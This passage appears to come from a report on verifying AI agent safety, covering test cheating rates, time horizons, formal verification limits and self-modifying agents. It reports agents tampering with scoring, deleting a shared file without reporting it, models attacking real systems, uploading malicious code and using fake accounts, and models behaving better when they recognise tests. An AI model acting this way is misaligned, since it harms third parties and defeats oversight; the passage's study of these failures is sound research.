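### How often agents cheat

Testing can answer the question "In what share of these scenarios does this model cheat?" Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public test results that the security company launched in December 2026, answers it for 20 models. It counts the runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, and averages over 25 scenarios.

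| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times.

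The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is much too large to be luck, but the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% could easily be, especially as five runs of one variant are less informative than single runs of five different ones. If a model never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, and those scenarios were a random sample of all ordinary tasks, it could still cheat in up to 11% of such tasks, according to the zero-failure formula with n = 25. The scenarios aren't a random sample, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote them. The results are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often the company's agent will cheat.

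The wording of the instructions also changes the result. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when given a prompt against cheating. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. They solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly, so the pass rate alone would overstate their skill.

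### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to find the length at which it succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the horizons of the best public models had reached several working days.

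METR (2026) explained in January that a model's time horizon describes how much human work it can replace at a 50% success rate. The model usually works much faster than a person, so a horizon of several days doesn't mean that it can work alone for several days. The estimates are imprecise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

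The measurement gets harder as models improve, because a model that completes nearly every task in the set has few failures to show where its limit lies. METR (2026) found in March that its results had therefore become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on older models.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. Most of the human times in METR's new set are therefore estimates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

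Tasks that require judgement have no automatic check. METR asked models to design tests that its researchers could use, and the researchers found none good enough, although they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Few such tasks exist, so it is hard to measure how fast models are improving at them.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for errors in the human times. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. This makes sense because if every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the growth rate stays the same. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled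 people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

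### When use differs from the test

The zero-failure limit applies only to cases from the source that the company sampled, and real work is often messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measurements with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as that at Google. According to Faisal, the horizons for real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google. The comparison is rough, since the estimates are extrapolations and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure, but it would take a large error to explain a factor of 33.

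The difference can be even greater when someone is looking for failures. Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to get past models' safeguards. In its November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the hardest model to break and 11.4% against the easiest. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 of them has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once even against the hardest model, and can then reuse the method that worked. A fraudster who finds one invoice that fools the company's agent will send more like it, however rare such invoices were in the test.

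### Trials that fail together

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the company's 3,000 test invoices consist of 100 from each of 30 suppliers, and the agent treats all invoices from the same supplier alike. It will fail on all 100 of a supplier's invoices or on none, so the company has run only 30 independent trials. If the agent makes no errors in the test, the upper bound on its failure rate is 9.5% of suppliers, not 0.1%.

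Other shared causes are harder to spot. If the company ran every trial on the same afternoon, it learned nothing about how the agent behaves at the end of the financial year or after the bank changes its software. In use, every copy of the agent has the same weights, so the copies may all fail for the same reason at the same time. An average of ten failures a day could mean ten each day, or 3,650 on one day of the year, which would be much harder to fix.

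A simple incident rate can be very misleading. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which Claude had reached the open internet and broken into other organisations' systems. That is about one run in 23,500. But all the incidents occurred in tests from one outside partner, and those tests had a fault in their setup. The risk was much higher than one in 23,500 when the fault was present, and Claude couldn't have reached those systems without it.

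### When a model takes a situation for a test

In those incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were acting on real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the three incidents from July and a fourth from January, which the first review had missed. After finding it, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

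In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* (2026) reports that 15 systems downloaded it, and that an older Claude model kept attacking after it began to suspect its target was real. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

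These models mistook reality for a test, but a model that correctly recognises a test and behaves better in it than in use is a greater danger to anyone who relies on test results. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 3,000 clean trials, only about 30 then provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so its failure rate there could again be as high as 9.5%. More trials of the same kind would help only slowly, and they wouldn't help at all if the model recognised every test.

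An investigation of another incident showed how hard it is to find out whether this is happening. In July 2026 UK AISI did 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks, with internet access on. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the models took 19 forbidden actions on the real internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a project whose developer was not involved in the test, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports forbidden actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, even if we treat the runs as independent.

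Newer models behaved much better when Anthropic and UK AISI tested them in similar situations. Anthropic suggests that better training may be part of the reason. UK AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Either explanation could account for the low rate of bad behaviour, so the rate alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often gave invalid grounds for concluding that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A model's remark that "this is only a simulation" may therefore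 be an excuse rather than the reason for what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The invoice company can avoid part of this problem because it has a gate. For a few months, it could give the agent every real invoice as it arrives, set the gate to hold all payments, and let its staff pay the bills as before. If the gate sends back the same confirmations as the bank would, the agent receives the same information as in real use and can't recognise the test. The trials also represent real use, at least while the invoices stay the same. At 50 invoices a working day, the company would have its 3,000 trials in about three months, but a test from March to May would include no year-end invoices.

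## Do a model's weights reveal more than its outputs?

In the previous section's black-box tests, the company judges the agent only by the payments it makes. If the company has the agent's code and weights, it can also examine them directly, which is called white-box examination. This would be worth doing if the weights revealed failures that no practical test would find. Agarwal argues that neither approach can produce a perfect verifier, but the argument is much stronger against tests than against verifiers that read the weights.

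### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal's main result is that no verifier for AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once. Every verifier either passes some misaligned system, fails to pass some aligned one, or takes too long. Agarwal gives two separate reasons:

- The *semantic barrier* is that a sound and complete verifier would have to solve problems that are too hard. They are NP-hard for ReLU networks, and Rice's theorem makes them undecidable for Turing-complete systems.
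- The *statistical barrier* is that a tractable verifier has time to try only finitely many inputs. Some misaligned system behaves exactly like an aligned one on all of those inputs, so a sound verifier has to reject both.

Both barriers rule out a verifier with all three properties, so the statistical barrier adds something only if it holds where the semantic barrier doesn't. Agarwal claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve.

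Agarwal's example is a family of simple systems, each with one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. Each system receives a number between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if the number is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, so that it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no input there can't tell them apart.

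If the tester chooses n inputs in advance, those inputs divide the range into n + 1 intervals, at least one of which has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. All systems with θ inside that interval give the same outputs. If the limit for θ lies in the middle of the interval, a sound tester has to reject them all, including the aligned half, which has a width of at least 1/(2(n + 1)). With nine inputs at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and a limit of 0.05, the tester rejects every aligned system.

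But a white-box verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05. This check is sound, complete and instant. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, yet the proof counts only the inputs that the verifier tries. The statistical barrier therefore applies to black-box testing and not to verifiers that read weights. If P equalled NP, a white-box verifier could use the weights to answer the usual questions about ReLU networks in polynomial time. The proofs about ACAS Xu already cover infinitely many inputs without testing each one.

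The bound also understates what tests can do, because it lets the limit for θ change after the tester has chosen the inputs. A company would know its own limit. A single test at 0.05 outputs 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05, so it misses only the system with θ = 0.05. Even a tester who doesn't know the limit can halve the possible range of θ with each test by choosing each input based on the earlier outputs. Nine tests then narrow θ to an interval of width 1/512.

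Agarwal also tested a white-box verifier on a network with two inputs and one layer of 32 ReLU neurons. Agarwal trained the network to output at least 0.5 on the square where both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The verifier calculated a range for each neuron, the simplest of the methods described earlier, on ten boxes of increasing size inside that square. It proved that the output was at least 0.5 on boxes covering up to 49% of the square, which no finite number of tests could do without the weights. On larger boxes its bounds were too loose to prove this, and for the whole square it could prove only that the output is at least 0.0002.

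Agarwal presents this shortfall as the gap that the statistical barrier guarantees, but a better method would close it. Each neuron switches on or off across one straight line, and 32 lines cut the square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest output is at a corner of some piece, and there are at most 564 corners. Running the network at those corners gives the exact answer, which may be that the property is false, since the network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points. A few hundred tests are therefore enough, but finding the right points requires the weights.

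### A version of Rice's theorem for circuits

The number of pieces grows very quickly in larger networks, and in those networks the semantic barrier is an obstacle. But Agarwal states it too broadly by applying it to every non-trivial semantic property. Whether a network scores one particular invoice above 0.5 is such a property, and we can settle it by running the network once.

Complexity theorists have tried to find out which semantic properties are hard to check in finite systems. They study circuits, which pass a fixed number of input bits through "and", "or" and "not" gates to produce an output bit. An engineer can rewrite any neural network with fixed precision as a set of circuits, one for each bit of its output.

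Every question about a circuit's input-output table is decidable, because a circuit with n input bits has only 2ⁿ possible inputs. A finite counterpart of Rice's theorem must therefore be about how quickly such questions can be decided. We can quickly find out what a circuit outputs when all its inputs are 0 by running it, so the simplest version, that no fast algorithm decides any non-trivial semantic property of circuits, is false.

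But a circuit can be run without access to its text, so *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first published in 2001) proposed a more careful version. It conjectured that if a fast randomised algorithm can decide a semantic property from a circuit's text, another can decide it by running the circuit on inputs of its choice, knowing only the circuit's size. Researchers now call this the Black-Box Hypothesis.

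If the hypothesis is true, P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. To find out whether a circuit ever outputs 1, a black-box tester may have to try nearly all 2ⁿ inputs, because there may be only one input that gives a 1, and it could be any of them. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could answer the question from the circuit's text, and the hypothesis would be false.

Barak and colleagues disproved a related conjecture, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The idea is easiest to see with an ordinary program that contains a long secret password, a secret reply and a secret bit:

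- If the program receives the password, it outputs the reply.
- If it receives the text of any program that answers the password with the reply, it outputs the secret bit.

Anyone who has the program's text can give it to the program as input and read off the secret bit. Someone who can only run the program would have to guess the password first. (A circuit's text is too long to be its own input, so the proof for circuits uses encryption to achieve the same effect.)

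This result doesn't disprove the Black-Box Hypothesis, because only circuits of this special kind have a secret bit. An algorithm that finds the bit only has to be right about those circuits, while the hypothesis concerns algorithms that are right about every circuit. *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) called the hypothesis "still a major open problem".

Researchers know more about properties that depend only on how many inputs give the output 1, such as "the fraud filter flags exactly half of all possible invoices". A random sample can show that the filter flags about half, but determining whether it flags exactly half is hard. As *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* explains, Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan showed that a fast test for any non-trivial property of this kind would give a fast randomised method for every problem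 in NP.

For example, suppose we had a fast test for whether a circuit outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs, and wanted to know whether a circuit C ever outputs 1. A method by Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani turns C into a short list of circuits. If C never outputs 1, neither does any circuit on the list. If C does, there is at least a 50% chance that some circuit on the list outputs 1 on exactly one input. Our test would detect that circuit because one is odd, and we could repeat the procedure until we were nearly certain.

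In *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) extended this argument to many other properties that can change when a single row of the table changes. They conjecture that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false exactly when there is a fairly fast way to tell whether a circuit ever outputs 1. If they are right, disproving the hypothesis would show that such a method exists, which would be surprising, and proving it would show that none exists, which would be difficult.

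White-box access provably helps for some restricted designs. Impagliazzo and colleagues give the example of read-once branching programs, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions where no path asks the same question twice. Suppose an agent uses such a flowchart, with 40 questions, to decide what to do with an invoice, and the company wants to know whether any combination of answers leads to the box "pay without approval". Someone with the chart can quickly search for a path from the start to that box. Every path corresponds to a possible set of answers, because no question comes up twice. A black-box tester might have to try all 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion.

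If a formula consists only of "and" and "or" and uses each of its n inputs once, a tester can reconstruct it from about n² well-chosen queries. Reading the formula's text would then tell the tester nothing more about its behaviour.

Chapman and Williams proved a version of the hypothesis for very weak verifiers, such as AC⁰ circuits, which can't check whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. For any non-trivial semantic property and any string y, we can write a circuit that first counts the 1s in y, then behaves like a circuit with the property if the count is odd and like one without it if the count is even. A verifier for the property could therefore also check whether y has an odd number of 1s. These weak verifiers can't do that, so they can't decide any such property of general circuits. Practical verifiers are far more powerful, so this result doesn't limit them.

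Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that even someone who can see all of a neural network's weights can't efficiently detect some hidden behaviours.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

These hardness results allow for circuits deliberately built to be difficult to analyse. But a network that works well after ordinary training may do so for a reason that its weights reveal. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, turned a similar intuition into a precise conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

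The intuition comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who suggested that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let us call a circuit *special* if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checker that receives a circuit and a piece of advice, and behaves as follows:

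- For every special circuit, some advice of polynomial length makes the checker accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

With n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. In a random circuit, each of these has about one chance in a million of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we expect about a million such outputs. The probability of getting none is about one in 10 to the power 455,000, if we treat the circuit as a random rearrangement of all the strings.

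An unlikely coincidence isn't surprising if it has enough chances to happen. As Hilton points out, we should expect something with a 1% chance in each of about a thousand cases to happen about ten times. But there are only about 10 to the power 70,000 circuits of the size the Center suggests for n = 20, so few that chance alone would almost certainly not make any of them special.

Special circuits do exist, however. One flips every bit, so an input that ends in 20 zeros gives an output that ends in 20 ones. The advice for this circuit could just be "it flips every bit". The conjecture implies that every special circuit has some feature that short advice can convey to the checker.

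The checker can't succeed just by running the circuit on a sample of inputs. If n is 100, a random circuit gives an output ending in 100 zeros for only about one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the relevant inputs. A sample would almost never include one of these inputs, so nearly every circuit would look special.

The checker's acceptance doesn't prove that a circuit is special, because the conjecture allows the checker to accept some circuits that aren't. If it had to reject all of those, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP would mean that whenever a circuit never does a certain thing, there is a short proof that it never does. A circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest without any visible pattern has about a 37% chance of being special. The checker would probably have to accept all circuits like this, even though most aren't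 special.

The Alignment Research Center hopes to find explanations of this kind for neural networks. A trained network makes far fewer errors than a random one, and the Center believes that the network's structure explains such surprising behaviour. An algorithm might use the explanation to estimate how often the invoice agent fails in ways too rare to test, or to notice when the agent approves an invoice for an unusual reason. People wouldn't have to understand the explanation, which could be as large as the network itself, according to the Center's *Competing with sampling*.

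Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that the right advice exists, and finding that advice may take too long. The advice also wouldn't guarantee that the agent never makes a forbidden payment, because the checker can accept a circuit that lacks the property.

The conjecture still appears to be open. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms. The no-coincidence principle holds for counting triangles in random graphs, but that problem is too simple to reveal much about circuits. The Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved in ZFC, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that are special by luck. If the conjecture turned out to be false, the Center might lose confidence in this way of explaining networks and change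 its research direction.

### Estimating averages from the weights

The Alignment Research Center has also set a more practical goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Its *AlgZoo* describes this as the conjecture that, given suitable advice, some method that works from a model's structure can estimate the model's accuracy at least as well as random testing with the same amount of computation.

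For example, suppose a neuron applies ReLU to a normally distributed input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We can calculate that its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, without running the neuron. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input is close to normally distributed, and similar calculations can work layer by layer.

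The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for wide networks with random weights, estimates made from the weights without running the network are more accurate than sampling. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network without loops.) But the method breaks down as the number of layers grows, according to AIcrowd, which runs a contest with the Center to find better methods. The contest offers at least 100,000 dollars in prizes, according to the Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

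These experiments estimate average outputs, so they don't show that a white-box method can find a rare failure that tests missed. They also use untrained networks, and AIcrowd calls the same task for trained ones "remarkably hard". Wu and Hilton's estimates for rare outputs, in the previous section, are more encouraging because they came from small trained transformers. But complete explanations are a long way off. *AlgZoo* presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers have yet to interpret, while a language model like the one in the invoice agent can have billions.

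## Can a proof of safety survive when the system changes itself?

A proof about a program covers only that program. Suppose the company proves that its invoice agent obeys the payment rule, and then someone changes a line of the agent's code. The new line might send 20,000 dollars without approval, and the earlier proof doesn't rule that out. How much of the proof still holds depends on what changed and what the proof assumed.

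Memory is the mildest case. The agent keeps notes on suppliers, so after a year it may treat the same invoice differently even though its code and weights haven't changed. A proof still holds if it allows for everything the notes could contain, but not if it assumes they are empty. Jilk points out that learning makes proofs harder because they have to allow for every history the agent could have learned from.

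Retraining changes the weights, so anything proved from the old weights needs a new proof. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, quickly weakened a model's safeguards even when the users meant no harm.

An agent may also write its successor, a new program that takes over its job. The company then needs a proof about a program it didn't write and may not understand.

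The gate's four-step proof still holds after all these changes, as long as they don't alter the gate or its control of the bank account. Proving a property is harder when it depends on the part that changes, or when the agent can change the gate.

### A rule that covers successors

Jilk's governor compares each proposed action with a rule that defines Good histories. If the agent may build successors, the rule has to forbid building bad ones. Otherwise the agent could obey the rule but build a successor to make the forbidden payment.

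But a successor can be any program. Suppose the agent proposes to install agent B from the proof of Rice's theorem. B simulates a program M on an input w and makes an unapproved payment if the simulation ends. Installing B is Good exactly when M runs forever on w. No algorithm can decide, for every M and w, whether M halts on w, so the rule itself is undecidable and no governor can apply it.

Jilk suggests requiring every successor to use the same governor, which means its inputs and outputs must keep the same types and meanings. Jilk also doubts whether an algorithm can always recognise which actions properly install the governor. The company can avoid this problem by having the agent only hand over the successor's text, which ordinary software then runs behind the existing gate. This rule is decidable because it is stricter than "build only Good successors". For example, it forbids a harmless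 successor that runs without a gate.

### A billion changes

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a self-improving AI needs something close to a proof for each change, because small risks accumulate. If each change has an independent chance p of making the system permanently unsafe, the chance that it is still safe after n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a million, the system has a 99.9% chance of surviving a thousand changes and a 37% chance of surviving a million. Its chance of surviving a billion is about one in 10⁴³⁴. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion changes, p would have to be about one in 100 billion. Testing a single change to that standard would take about 300 billion clean trials.

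With proofs, the changes mostly share the same remaining risks. If the proof checker has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a dangerous bug, that chance adds at most one in a million to the risk of the whole series, however many changes there are.

The argument is weaker for systems that change slowly or whose mistakes people can reverse. A system updated once a week goes through about 520 updates in ten years, so if p is one in a million, the total risk is about 0.05%. A company that notices a bad update can often restore the previous version.

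The risk per change may also fall over time. If the nth change has a p/n² chance of failure, the total risk never exceeds 1.65p. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate that screens changes can keep the total risk bounded this way and still accept useful changes. The result is discouraging for classifiers, which are gates that judge each change from a few measured features, because safe and unsafe changes can have similar features.

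In Scrivens's main example, the features of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. The gate evaluates a million proposed changes, and its chances of accepting an unsafe one, added up over all the proposals, may not exceed 1. Even if all the proposals are safe, the best possible classifier accepts only about 87 of them on average. A verifier that can prove the safety of half the safe changes would accept 500,000. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), a companion paper, reports that classifiers failed to meet Scrivens's conditions in all 18 configurations tested.

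The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier is given only a summary of each change, while the verifier checks the exact weights. The limit of 87 applies to any gate given only the summary, so part of the verifier's advantage comes from having more information.

### Löb's theorem

Proving each change safe runs into a problem that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose Agent 1 acts only when it can prove, in some proof system S, that the action is safe. Suppose also that it could build Agent 2, which uses the same policy and proof system but finds good actions faster. Agent 1 can't check Agent 2's future actions one by one, because it can't determine in advance what they will be. It needs a general argument that Agent 2 does only what S proves safe, and that whatever S proves safe is safe.

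Löb's theorem, from 1955, creates a problem for the second half of that argument. It states that if S can prove "if S proves A, then A is true", then S can already prove A. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can therefore establish that its own proof of a statement would be reliable only when it can already prove that statement.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency:

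1. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A is true".
2. Add the axiom "A is false" to S. The enlarged system can now prove that S does not prove A.
3. That amounts to proving the enlarged system consistent, because the new axiom causes a contradiction only if S proves A.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent. So S proves A.

Now let A be the statement "this unapproved payment of 20,000 dollars is safe", which S can refute. If S could prove "if S proves this payment safe, then it is safe", S would also prove that the payment is safe, which would make S inconsistent. A consistent S therefore can't prove the general principle that Agent 1 needs, so Agent 1 can't approve even an exact copy of itself by this argument.

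This obstacle blocks only arguments that rely on the successor's reasoning, and it is different from undecidability. If Agent 1 can show directly from Agent 2's code that every payment goes through the gate, Löb's theorem doesn't block the proof. Sceptics therefore doubt that the obstacle matters in practice, since an AI could choose successors that are easy to analyse. Defenders of the research reply that the first version can't analyse the millionth, whose design it may not understand, so it eventually has to trust its successors to check their own successors. That reply is convincing only if nothing outside the agents does the checking.

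### Ways round the obstacle

One option is to give each successor a weaker proof system. S can often prove that a weaker system is reliable, so Agent 1 can trust a successor that uses it. But each generation can then prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed endless series of agents that avoid this loss. However, Weaver (2013) writes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that the constructions have "a nonstandard flavor".

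Weaver shows that the problem also arises without a successor. Suppose the invoice agent may make a payment only after proving that it complies with the rules, and an assistant program reports that it has found such a proof in S. Even given the premise that the assistant never makes mistakes in applying S, the agent can't infer that the payment complies, so it has to go through the whole proof itself. We could also let the agent pay when it proves "S proves that the payment complies". But it might prove only "either the payment complies or S proves that it does", which should be enough but doesn't permit the payment under the new rule.

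Weaver's solution adds the notion of an "assertible" statement, meaning one that has a perfect justification. The enlarged system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and the agent may act on any assertible statement. The system avoids Löb's theorem because it has no general rule that assertible statements are true. It also gives up the principle that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

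This works for an assistant that only proves things. For a successor that also acts, Weaver needs an endless series of licences, each slightly stricter than the one before, and calls the result "admittedly nonstandard". Weaver also gives a simpler option, which is to forbid the second agent to act or to limit which parts of its code an agent may rewrite.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens what agents assume about themselves. What its agents know is true, but they don't always know whether they know something, and their beliefs need only be consistent. The drawback is that such an agent can't treat its successor's beliefs as guaranteed to be true.

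Agents could also reason probabilistically instead of requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to such agents, and sketches conditions under which they would preserve their own properties. But if each successor is only probably safe, the risk again accumulates with each change.

For the invoice company, the simplest solution is to keep the proof checker outside the agent, where no version can alter it. The first version has a proof that it obeys the rule, and the checker lets a new version replace the current one only if the new version comes with a valid proof that it does too. If S never proves a false statement about the rule, every version obeys the rule, however many there are. No agent has to prove that S is reliable, because the company assumes it.

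The company could even install a faster checker if it had a proof that the new checker accepts only what the old one would. That is an ordinary statement about two programs, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a proof of it. But the agent could never get a stronger proof system approved using proofs in S alone, so the company would have to decide whether to adopt one.

Jilk warned in 2016 that requiring a new proof for every revision would be a very large burden. AI has since made such proofs easier to produce for some ordinary code, such as the translated CompCert compiler.

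### Must a system stop changing to be certified?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. The argument rests on a theorem about change rules, which are algorithms that take any program and return its next version. What the next version computes must depend only on what the current one computes.

A program is *steady* if the change does not alter whether it is safe. Being steady is a semantic property. If some programs are steady under the change rule and others are not, the property is also non-trivial, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program. Gumbau Mezquita's conditions guarantee that both kinds of program exist, because they require the idle program to stay unsafe and at least one safe program to become unsafe.

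The paper then concludes that even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be safe. The paper's own example shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, "safe" means that a program halts on every input, and the change makes it run forever on every input except 0. No program is safe after that change, so the answer for any safe program is "no". The theorem's question is undecidable only because we may not know whether the program is safe to begin with.

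The conclusion does hold for some other change rules. Suppose today's agent only writes notes. On input number n, it writes "urgent" if M has halted on w within n steps, and "routine" otherwise. Tomorrow's version will send 20,000 dollars without approval whenever today's agent would have written "urgent". Today's agent is safe because it never sends money. Tomorrow's version breaks the rule exactly when M halts on w.

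This repaired version rules out a general method for certifying all systems, but a particular system can still be certified even if it keeps changing. For example, an agent might put its version number at the bottom of every email and make all its payments through the gate. Each version computes a different function, so the agent never stops changing, but the gate's proof covers every version.

The fixed checker allows much larger changes. It only has to determine whether a given text is a valid proof, which is decidable, rather than whether an arbitrary change is safe. However, it rejects safe changes for which nobody has found a proof, including some that have no proof in S.

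Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though this rules out some self-improvement. Another option discussed in the paper is to require a proof after each change. The old version can keep paying invoices while the checker examines the new one, so the system doesn't have to stop and wait for the check, contrary to the paper's objection. With a fixed checker, the same argument covers every step, so the certificates for each version add up to a certificate for the whole series, despite another objection that they never do.

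### Who checks the supervisor?

A company might instead have a second AI supervise the first, and a third supervise the second. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this chain never ends. A supervisor able to judge everything a general AI might do must be Turing-complete, and if it also modifies itself, the theorem about change rules applies to it. The top supervisor in any finite chain is therefore uncertified.

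The argument depends on the supervisors modifying themselves. The paper assumes that they do this but doesn't prove that they must, and a program can be Turing-complete without ever changing its own code. The theorem also doesn't rule out a proof about one particular supervisor.

A checker also does not have to be as capable as the system it checks. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a weaker supervisor sees only a limited part of the system's behaviour, so some violation will always escape it. That is true of a supervisor that only watches outputs. A related theorem in the paper describes a system that changes at every stage, passes every finite test and is never safe. But a proof checker only has to check an argument that somebody else has found, and that argument covers all possible outputs. The regress can therefore end with a small, fixed checker that people examine once.

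The regress is more serious when a supervisor has to use judgement. If a second AI decides which invoices are fraudulent and a third decides whether the second was right, neither can be proved correct, because there is no exact specification to prove it against, and adding a fourth AI wouldn't provide one.

### Certified updates to neural networks

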